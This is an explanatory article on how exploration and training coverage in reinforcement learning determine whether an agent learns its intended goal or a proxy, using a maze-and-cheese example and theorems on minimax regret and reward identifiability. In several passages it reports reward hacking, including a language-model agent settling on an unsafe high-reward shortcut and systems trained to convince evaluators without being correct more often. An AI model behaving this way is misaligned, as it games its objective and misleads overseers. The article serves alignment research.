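# How exploration coverage shapes which objectives a reinforcement learning agent learns

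## Why a reward signal can leave an agent's goal undecided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, without being shown the right actions. A learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and in the later stages of training language models.

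A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the situations it meets. Coverage is the range of situations and actions in its experience, and exploration means trying actions other than those that currently look best. Both can affect what the agent will aim for outside its training situations, which reward can't always determine. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, the agent earns the same reward there whichever goal it pursues, and the learning algorithm has no evidence for preferring either.

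*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that searches mazes for a piece of cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. The designer wants the mouse to pursue the cheese, so this is the intended goal. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, a different objective that calls for nearly the same behaviour in most training situations. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse following either goal takes the same route and earns the same reward.

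### The parts of the learning problem

At each time step the mouse is in a state, made up of its position, the walls of the maze and the location of the cheese. It takes an action (up, down, left or right), then enters a new state and receives a reward, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mouse's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A level, which some papers call a "context", is one specific maze with its walls, starting square and cheese location.

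Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The usual formula multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little under 1. With γ = 0.95, cheese after 10 steps is worth about 0.60 and cheese after 40 steps about 0.13, so a high return requires reaching the cheese quickly. Many algorithms also estimate each state's value, the return the mouse can expect from that state onward.

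On-policy methods learn from experience the current policy has just generated, then discard it. Off-policy methods can improve one policy using experience that another policy generated, for instance by replaying old episodes. They have their own coverage requirement: the data must include, at least occasionally, every action that the policy being improved might take.

The last basic term is occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026), a paper on exploration without rewards, treats it as the long-run frequency of visits. Occupancy is useful here because it turns the return into a simple sum. If d(s,a) is the occupancy of action a in state s, then the policy's average reward per step is

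Σ d(s,a) · R(s,a)

over all states and actions. The discounted return has the same form, except that later visits count for less. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build much of their theory on this linearity. For the mouse, compare a reward for cheese with a reward for the corner. The gap between what the two pay a given policy is

Σ d(s,a) · (R_cheese(s,a) − R_corner(s,a)).

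A term in this sum is zero if the two rewards agree at that state and action, or if the policy never takes that action in that state. So two quite different reward functions can give a policy exactly the same return if they differ only in state-action pairs it never visits.

### What it means to pursue a goal

Calling "go to the corner" the mouse's goal describes what the mouse does, and doesn't imply that the network contains a wish or even a single stored objective. The description is useful in new situations. During training the cheese is in the corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" fit the mouse's behaviour equally well until someone moves the cheese.

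*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of the failure. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. The reward is correct throughout training. For example, a mouse has misgeneralized its goal if it navigates an unfamiliar maze without a mistake but stops in an empty corner. If it ran into walls instead, it would have lost its capability, which is a separate kind of failure.

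Their formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On the "agent" explanation, τ comes from a policy that pursues some reward function R. On the "device" explanation, it comes from some fixed rule d that optimizes nothing. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d)

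A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a small gridworld. For a path to the square where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower values mean the path is more likely, so this path clearly counts as goal-directed. For a policy that got stuck after its starting square changed, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability of the agent explanation was about 7 percent.

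The definition specifies goal-directedness formally but leaves open what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Langosco and colleagues themselves concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Experimenters therefore tend to use cruder measures. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put each agent in 100 mazes for every pair of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Although training had never required the agents to rank those objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of pairs held back from the fitting. This is decent evidence that describing agents as having goals captures a regularity in their behavior, at least in mazes.

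In one agent that Langosco and colleagues examined, the component that chose actions and the component that estimated values had learned different proxies, so an agent's goal doesn't necessarily sit in one place inside the network.

### Levels presented and states tried

Training can be too narrow in its environment coverage or its state coverage. Environment coverage is which levels the agent trains on and how often, and the designer sets it when choosing or generating levels. State coverage is which states the agent visits and which actions it tries within those levels, and it depends on the agent's policy and how it explores.

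Suppose a mouse searches every square of ten thousand mazes, and the cheese is always in the corner. Its state coverage is complete, but its environment coverage includes no maze that could distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Now suppose that every maze also has a lever down a side passage, and that pulling it moves the cheese somewhere else. These mazes can distinguish the two goals, but a mouse that always takes the direct route to the corner never sees the cheese move.

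Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of encountering it during training. One of their test environments has four connected rooms. Exploration can bring the agent to new squares but can't move a doorway or the goal, so a new level is reachable only if its doorways and goal location match those of some training level. They also find that wider exploration of the training levels can improve performance even in unreachable levels. However, they measure performance by return, which can drop in a new level either because the agent gets lost or because it competently navigates to the wrong place, so return alone doesn't show which goal the agent has learned.

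The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its policy. This produces short detours but very few long ones. With ε = 0.1 and four possible actions, the chance of one particular move against the policy is 0.025 per step. The chance of five such moves in a row is about one in a hundred million, so the agent will almost never reach a lever five squares down the wrong passage.

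An exploration bonus gives the agent extra reward for visiting states or trying actions that are new or rare. The classic count-based version trains the agent on

R(s,a) + β / √N(s,a)

where N(s,a) counts the agent's earlier tries of action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. At a count of 4 the bonus is half what it was at a count of 1, and at 100 it is a tenth. The method goes back to Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. The square root has a statistical reason: an agent's uncertainty about rewards and about the effects of its actions shrinks at the same rate, as one over the square root of the number of tries.

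Raw counts are of little use when the state is a screen image, because the same image hardly ever recurs and nearly every count is zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the count with a "pseudo-count", calculated from a model that assigns a probability to each image. If the probability of an image rises a lot after the model is updated on it once more, the image was unfamiliar and its pseudo-count is low. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. The experiment measured coverage and score in a setting without competing goals.

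A novelty bonus can reward an agent for seeking novelty that isn't useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either inspect an alarm or keep a randomly changing display switched on. Over a long enough horizon, the count-based bonus is larger for keeping the display on, because the display keeps producing different labels, even though they carry no information about the world. A mouse with such a display in its maze could collect bonuses indefinitely and never go near the lever. Random actions and novelty bonuses also operate only within the levels that training presents.

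### Four conditions for experience to favour one goal

A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less intended reward than pursuing the intended goal. Moving the cheese doesn't always create one. If the cheese lies on the only passage to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse eats it on the way. Before experience can favour "go to the cheese" over "go to the corner", four things have to hold:

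1. A distinguishing situation is reachable in training.
2. The agent visits it.
3. The agent tries actions there that earn different rewards.
4. The resulting experience weighs enough in the updates to change the policy.

Reachability fails if the cheese is in the corner in every training maze and nothing the mouse does can move it. The two rewards then agree on every state and action that any policy could reach. If we ran the whole training twice with the same random numbers, once rewarding the cheese and once rewarding the corner, every reward and every update would be the same, and both runs would end with identical networks. A better exploration method wouldn't help, because the mouse would still receive identical rewards in both runs. In a maze with the cheese far from the corner, that network can't do what the designers of both rewards wanted.

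In such a case, the outcome depends on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit its training equally well. Exploration might still shift the outcome, because it changes which images the network trains on and so perhaps which features it learns. But it can't supply evidence about which goal the designer meant. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. There, behaviour can be optimal under two rewards that would diverge in situations nobody has observed. To illustrate the problem, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. No amount of exploring the training mazes could have shown whether the designer cared about colour or shape. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also accept this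 limit. They say that if no level available before deployment separates the goals, designers may need another source of information, such as an expert the agent can ask when a situation looks unfamiliar.

An agent may never visit a situation even if it could reach it. If one maze in 10,000 has its cheese away from the corner and training lasts 5,000 episodes, the mouse has about a 61 percent chance of never meeting such a maze. Presenting more of those mazes fixes this, but exploring the others does not. Exploration helps most in the mazes with levers, where every episode offers a route to a distinguishing situation and the mouse only needs to leave its usual path.

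An agent can visit a distinguishing situation without learning to pursue the reward there. Suppose the mouse starts in a maze with the cheese on the far side, runs to the corner as usual, and waits there until time runs out. The whole episode was a distinguishing situation, but the mouse received no reward. If the algorithm had predicted a reward, the shortfall may make the run to the corner somewhat less likely next time, but it doesn't make the route to the cheese any more likely than a route to any other part of the maze. For the updates to favor the route to the cheese, the mouse has to reach the cheese at least once, by a random detour or by luck, so that there is a rewarded episode to compare with the unrewarded ones.

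Even when an agent encounters experience that separates two goals, that experience may carry too little weight in training to change what it learns. Suppose one maze in a thousand separates the goals and the best possible return in each maze is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 of average return. Because training has finite time and precision, a shortfall that small can easily remain at the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem. The algorithm also affects how much a rare success counts, since an on-policy method uses it once and discards it, while an off-policy method can store the episode and replay it many times. Weltevrede and colleagues describe a problem with replay. Many algorithms update the value of a state using the estimated value of the next state and action. When exploration takes the agent somewhere its policy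 seldom goes, that next estimate also rests on little data, so the agent may train on the right states but with inaccurate value estimates.

Meeting all four conditions makes the agent more likely to learn the intended goal but does not guarantee it. A large network could learn "go to the corner, except in mazes that look like these few", which fits the rare mazes without generalizing from them. The problem also arises only above some minimum level of coverage. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent needs fairly diverse training to acquire robust skills. Without it, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail in a new maze. The mouse that competently reaches the wrong place trained on mazes varied enough to teach it to navigate new ones, but the cheese's position varied too little to distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

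### When the reward itself is wrong

So far the reward has been correct, because the mouse is rewarded for getting the cheese wherever it lies. In reward hacking, an agent earns high reward by exploiting a flaw, without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases by whether the flaw is in the scoring rule or in an environment with bugs and omissions that let the agent bypass the challenge, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. If the mouse's reward came from a sensor that detects the cheese but also fires whenever the mouse leans on a certain wall, a mouse that learned to lean on the wall would be hacking its reward.

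Both literatures use the word "proxy", but for different things. Skalse and colleagues use it for the imperfect reward function that the designer wrote and the agent trained on. In goal misgeneralization, the designer wrote the right reward, and "proxy" describes what the agent does instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two by calling the designer's error "goal misspecification". Its example is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

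Langosco and colleagues suggest testing unwanted behaviour by applying the training reward to it. The mouse leaning on the wall scores highly, but the mouse in the empty corner scores nothing, so a designer who can put it in mazes where the corner is empty during training can use the reward to correct it.

Wider coverage should therefore favour the intended goal when the reward is correct, because the agent experiences more situations that distinguish that goal from others, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a flaw if the reward has one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) links reward hacking to coverage by defining it relative to a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. The written reward correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, but may diverge from it arbitrarily where the base policy rarely or never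 goes. Hacking occurs when a policy that optimizes the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy. Exploration can therefore lead an agent to flaws that it couldn't exploit if it stayed among familiar states and actions.

Continued exploration also does not reliably lead an agent away from a flaw once it has found one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), prompting a language-model agent to consider unexplored regions made it explore more at first. After it found a high-reward shortcut, it settled later on the same unsafe policy that it reached without the prompt.

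The two problems can also occur in the same maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the goals, but they acknowledge that in practice designers may have misspecified it in exactly such edge cases. If the mouse's sensor misfires mainly in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, training on more of those mazes weakens "go to the corner" and strengthens "lean on the wall".

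## Proofs about situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized the mouse's problem and proved two theorems about it. The first shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a mouse that runs to the corner if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. The second rules this out for an objective that scores a policy by its worst levels instead of its average one. In both theorems, the damage is the loss of return under the intended goal.

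### Sorting levels by whether they separate two goals

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are an example. Training in such a level never penalizes a policy that is optimal for the proxy.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy gets an intended return more than C below the best possible. For example, suppose the best intended return in a maze is 1, C is 0.5, and the proxy is reaching the corner. The maze is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for reaching the corner gets an intended return below 0.5.

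The words "at least one" make this definition broad. In the maze environment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the episode ends when the mouse eats the cheese. If the cheese blocks the only passage to the corner, the mouse can never reach it, so every policy, even standing still, earns zero under the corner goal and is therefore optimal for it. The maze then counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse heading for the corner would eat the cheese on the way. This is why the category's full name is "possibly" distinguishing.

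When C is 0, every level falls into one of the two classes. When C is larger, some levels fall into neither, because the proxy costs something there but never more than C. The theorems assume that neither training nor deployment (use after training) includes such in-between levels. Four numbers then describe the problem:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| α | probability that a training level is C-distinguishing | 0.01 |
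| β | probability that a deployment level is C-distinguishing | 0.9 |
| C | loss of intended return that some optimal proxy policy exceeds in such a level | 0.5 |
| ε | how far from the best possible score training may stop | 0.02 |

The definition requires only that α is smaller than β. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1, where training almost never separates the goals and deployment almost always does. The theorems allow for imperfect training by assuming only that it finds some policy within the tolerance ε of the best.

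### Theorem 1: average return tolerates the proxy

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment pursues the proxy optimally and loses more than β × C of intended return.

The proof builds this policy one level at a time. In each C-distinguishing level, it picks a proxy-optimal behaviour that loses more than C, which exists by definition. In every other level, it picks any proxy-optimal behaviour. In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α × 1 = 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment, it loses more than 0.5 in nine levels out of ten, so its average loss is more than 0.45. If the best return is 1 in every maze and the mouse waits in the corner, it averages a return of 0.99 in training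 and 0.10 in deployment.

When α exceeds ε, the tolerance can exclude a policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level. Such a policy loses more than α × C in training, so the tolerance excludes it once α × C reaches ε, which happens at α = 0.04 in the example. Between 0.02 and 0.04, whether the policy is excluded depends on how much more than C it loses.

Even a large α does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal, because α measures how often distinguishing levels occur but not which kinds occur. If all the distinguishing mazes in training have the cheese in the top-right corner, a mouse could learn to check two corners and still ignore cheese in the middle, because levels that never occur in training do not affect average return.

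Rarity alone doesn't cause the failure, though. If training were exact (ε = 0) and every maze had some chance of appearing, only a policy that was optimal in every maze would reach the maximum, however rare some mazes were.

Theorem 1 proves that a bad policy is possible but doesn't establish which policy training will find. The same tolerance also allows a mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that gets lost in one maze out of fifty. The policy in the proof could even be a huge lookup table that no network would learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly that they characterize what is possible and do not model inductive bias. A network could plausibly learn "go to the corner" because the rule is simple, but the support for this comes from outside the theorem, including from experiments such as theirs, in which agents did follow the proxy when distinguishing mazes were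 rare.

### Theorem 2: worst-case regret does not

Regret is the gap between the return a policy gets in a level and the best return possible there. A mouse waiting in an empty corner has a regret of 1 if it could have earned 1 by fetching the cheese. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy has zero regret because no higher return is possible.

The minimax expected regret objective looks for the policy whose regret is lowest under the distribution of levels that is worst for it:

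minimize over policies π: the maximum, over level distributions Λ, of Regret(π, Λ)

This can be pictured as a game between an agent and an adversary, a program that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret. The decision rule goes back to Leonard Savage. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, made it an objective for choosing training levels and compared it with two alternatives. Drawing levels at random (domain randomization) treats all possibilities as equally likely, and it seldom produces the structured mazes an agent most needs to practise on. An adversary that simply minimizes the agent's return can wall off the cheese, so that every policy scores zero, including the corner-seeker. A regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing from such a maze, because regret is zero when even the best policy scores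 zero.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists, returns fall into a success band and a failure band, and the gap between the bands is wider than either band. The condition on the gap is easy to violate by accident. It holds in the cheese experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the discount factor is 0.999 and the limit is 128 steps, so successful mice earn between about 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, slow successes would earn almost nothing, and the success band would be much wider than the gap below it.

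Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't need the two bands. Any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε of intended return in deployment. The argument is short:

1. The policy observes the level, so a single policy can take the best route in every maze. Its regret is zero everywhere, and so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels.
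3. The deployment distribution is one of those distributions.

In the example, the policy loses at most 0.02 in deployment, whereas the proxy policy of Theorem 1 lost more than 0.45. The bound doesn't depend on α, β or C. It also doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so a designer doesn't have to guess which proxy to worry about.

However, a given ε is much harder to achieve in Theorem 2 than in Theorem 1, where it applied to an average over training levels. Here the adversary may put all its weight on one maze, so the policy has to come within 0.02 of the best return in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must be an ε-approximate solution to the minimax problem. Theorem 2 is thus close to a restatement of what it means to do well everywhere. It identifies the right objective but leaves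 open whether a training method can achieve it.

If the adversary always finds a distribution whose regret is within η of the maximum, rather than the maximum itself, the bound on the loss grows from ε to ε + η. In the example, an adversary that misses the maximum by 0.1 raises the bound to 0.12. One that never finds the distinguishing mazes could miss it by 1, which would make the bound too large to rule out any loss.

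### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee in Theorem 2 applies to the reward the designer wrote down, even if it differs from the true one. If every policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most δ in any level, a policy from Theorem 2 loses at most ε + 2δ of true return, which is 0.22 for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1. If the mouse's sensor rewards leaning on a wall, δ may be close to 1. In that case the adversary makes the problem worse, because it selects mazes where the mouse has not yet learned to lean.

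The theorem also requires the deployment levels to be in the set the adversary chooses from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of environments now let designers train agents in a very wide range of situations. This is reasonable for mazes and some robots, but the theorem does not cover deployment levels that the simulator cannot generate.

The assumption that the policy observes the level is more technical, but minimax regret training can fail without it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the agent gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. It can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 that training cannot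 remove. The environment also contains ordinary, fully visible mazes where the most the agent can earn is 0.9. Even an agent that ignores the goal in all of these has a regret of only 0.9 there, so the adversary keeps presenting the two T-shaped mazes, each half of the time, and the agent stops improving on the rest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their bound for such cases by adding a term to ε. The term is the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst distribution minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment consists of the ordinary mazes, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. This is more than the agent could lose, so a corner-seeking policy would be consistent with the theorem.

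Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in rounds. After each round, they freeze the agent's behaviour in every history that can arise in the levels already chosen, then let the adversary pick from the remaining levels. They prove that this keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. Their results cover regret and return but not competing goals, though the same method should restore some protection against proxies. The full method runs until the adversary has used every level, which they concede is infeasible in practice.

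Regret is also hard to calculate because it depends on the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use its best return instead. Other methods, as *TRACED* (2025) explains, estimate regret from the agent's own experience, for instance by treating the highest return it has achieved in the level as the best possible. Suppose the mouse has never found the cheese in some maze. Its highest and current returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. The adversary then has no reason to choose that maze again. So a method meant to improve environment coverage can depend on state coverage, because the agent has to find the cheese by chance before its estimated regret can rise above 0. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *TRACED* and *Improving Regret Approximation for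 Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An older set of proofs, from inverse reinforcement learning, approaches the same ambiguity from the side of an observer who has only the agent's behaviour to go on. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a result by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

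(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The inequality means that the agent cannot gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good.

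Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what is optimal in any environment. The rest matters, as an example from Amin and Singh shows. An agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be worth a little too, with the agent passing through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Watching the agent longer in that grid can't settle the question, but moving the walls can. When x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y.

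Each new environment adds inequalities, and only rewards that satisfy all of them remain candidates. An experimenter who can design any environment can narrow the candidates quickly. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state the same way. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes about 21 environments. A single maze gives poor results. In simulated 10-by-10 grids where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1, the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried had a largest error of more than 5.

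Observing agents in more environments doesn't always help identify their reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments determine the reward up to a constant. The test assumes that agents value variety in their actions as well as reward, so their action probabilities reveal how strong their preferences are. Observing one such agent leaves one unknown number per state. Observing two agents with the same reward in different environments gives twice as many unknowns, linked by equations, and the reward is determined exactly when the matrix of those equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. But no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes on its own and that the agent cannot influence, such as the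 weather, because a bonus for sunny days would never change what the agent does. For the same reason, predicting behaviour often doesn't require identifying the reward completely.

An agent learning from reward is in one respect better off than an observer, because it receives the reward and doesn't have to infer it from choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that a learner that knows the return of every possible trajectory from the starting states still can't determine the rewards of transitions that no policy can reach. It also can't rule out potential shaping, an adjustment to the reward that never affects which policies are optimal. An observer who sees only the trajectories of an optimal agent knows much less, because the reward in states the agent never visits could be almost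 anything that would not have made going there worthwhile. An agent therefore gets all the evidence a level contains about the goal by trying everything in it, but not by watching or practising one good route.

The comparison also makes training look better at ruling out candidates than it is. The observer rules out a candidate after a single contradiction, however unusual the environment that produced it. A learning algorithm does not eliminate candidates this way, and by Theorem 1 training can stop with the corner-seeking policy intact even though one maze in a hundred contradicts it.

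*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict what a trained agent will do in a new environment. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each one works on its usual patients. It then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. Even with complete data on the system's earlier behaviour, an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose, because the first treatment's advantage in the system's own estimation could lie anywhere from −0.8 to 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Data from several environments in which the system is competent narrow such ranges. The original range widens to between −0.82 and 0.64 if the system has learned a proxy for health that agrees with the true marker at least 90 percent of the time when the marker indicates health. If nothing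 is known about how the proxy relates to the marker, the range is −1 to 1, and past behaviour gives no basis for a prediction.

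## What measures of coverage count and what they miss

Past behaviour alone often doesn't predict well what an agent will do in a new environment, but a designer usually also has a record of the agent's training experience. In principle, a number calculated from that record could show whether the agent ever had a chance to learn the intended goal rather than a proxy. Researchers have developed several measures of coverage, but they designed them to test whether an agent has enough data to earn a high return.

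### Counts and entropy

The simplest measure is the fraction of states that the agent visits at least once. In large environments nobody knows the total number of states, so *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides by a reference dataset instead:

SACo(D) = u(D) / u(D_ref)

Here u is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, and D_ref is a dataset of the same size from the same environment. The measure comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data.

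A coverage count can track performance, but it guarantees nothing by itself. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained agents to schedule jobs from recorded solutions and argues that performance depended more on state-action coverage (SACo) than on the quality of those solutions. It attributes this partly to a reward that matched the objective exactly and arrived throughout the episode. The study measured scheduling performance in a setting without competing goals.

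A count also treats one visit the same as a thousand. The entropy of state occupancy takes frequency into account:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) · log d(s)

The entropy H of an agent's state visits is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. Raising e to the power of H gives an effective number of states. If a mouse visits all 100 squares of a maze but spends half its time in one square and divides the rest evenly among the others, the fraction of squares visited is 1, but the effective number of states is only about 20.

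*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for maximizing this entropy. The algorithm estimates how often its current mixture of policies visits each state, then creates an artificial reward that is larger for rarely visited states. It finds a good policy for that reward, adds the policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeats. The mixture's entropy provably comes within any chosen distance of the highest achievable value. Recent work such as *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) still treats uniform long-run coverage as the aim of exploration and looks for more efficient ways to reach it. The entropy formula doesn't include the environment's own reward, so two runs that visit each state equally often have the same entropy, regardless of what the designer wanted the agent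 to do.

### Concentrability and coverability

Theorists usually prefer a measure that compares the data with what other policies would do. For data with distribution μ over state-action pairs, the concentrability coefficient is

C(μ) = max over policies π and pairs (s,a) of d_π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) calculate the ratio separately for each time step. Suppose some policy would spend 10 percent of its time at a lever, but only 0.1 percent of the data comes from there. The ratio is 100, so concentrability is at least 100. If some policy can reach a state-action pair that never appears in the data, concentrability is infinite.

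Low concentrability helps guarantee a return close to the best possible. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline method, repeatedly fits value estimates to the recorded rewards and its own previous estimates. The number of samples it needs to find a policy within ε of the best return grows only polynomially with episode length, 1/ε, C(μ) and the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. This guarantee requires completeness, meaning that the candidate functions can represent the result of every update.

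Concentrability does not measure how rare a level is. If one training maze in a hundred has the cheese away from the corner, that probability of 0.01 appears in both d_π and μ, because no policy can change it, and it cancels. If training includes no such mazes, they don't enter the calculation at all. A mouse could therefore have excellent concentrability even if every training maze has the cheese in the corner.

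A weaker version takes the ratio only for the optimal policy, so it depends on the goal. In a maze with cheese on the far side, data from a corner-seeking mouse have a ratio of 1, or perfect coverage, for the best policy for reaching the corner, but an infinite ratio for the best policy for reaching the cheese. This version is enough for some offline methods, but Xie and colleagues proved that the existence of such coverage does not ensure efficient learning when an agent has to collect its own data.

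Coverability is the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve, so it describes the environment and not a particular run. Xie and colleagues showed that it equals a sum of the highest probabilities with which any policy can reach each pair:

C_cov = min over μ of C(μ) = max over time steps h of Σ max over π of d_π,h(s,a)

Suppose a lift takes the mouse to one of 100 rooms at random, and each room offers four actions. The mouse can reach each of the 400 room-action pairs with a probability of at most 0.01, so these maximum probabilities sum to 4 at that step. If the mouse could choose the room, it could reach any one pair with probability 1, and the sum would be 400. Coverability is high when different policies lead to largely separate parts of an environment, and the number of states matters less.

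Xie and colleagues proved that under completeness an existing algorithm, GOLF, learns efficiently whenever coverability is low. Its total shortfall in return over T episodes grows roughly as √(C_cov · T), so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. GOLF doesn't need to be given the best data distribution. However, low coverability isn't enough for every kind of learner. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives an example with constant coverability where a learner that only searches a given set of policies, without assumptions about value functions, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length.

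### Why a guarantee about return does not predict the goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the strongest of these guarantees, which holds for every reward at once. The agent explores without any reward, and the reward is supplied afterwards. The algorithm treats reaching each state at each time step as a temporary goal, learns policies that reach it, and then runs those policies to collect data. From this one dataset, a planner can compute a policy within ε of the best return for each of any number of reward functions. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, compared with linear growth when a single reward is known in advance.

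This guarantee applies equally to any goal. A planner could use the same dataset to compute a near-optimal policy for reaching the cheese or one for reaching the corner, depending on the reward the designer supplies. Good coverage does help in one way, because an agent that has tried every action in every reachable state often enough has also seen the reward for each. If the reward is correct and the agent stores a separate value for every state, little ambiguity remains about what to do in those states.

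A trained network has to generalize to levels it has never seen, and guarantees about return in the training environment don't extend to them. Even within training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem implies that an agent can pursue either the intended goal or the proxy and still get a return within ε of the best, if levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. Jin and colleagues' algorithm also ignores states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability δ, because they barely affect average return. In practice this omits very little, so the rarity of distinguishing levels is usually a bigger problem. For 100 states, episodes of 20 steps and ε = 0.02, for example, their formula gives a δ of one in four million.

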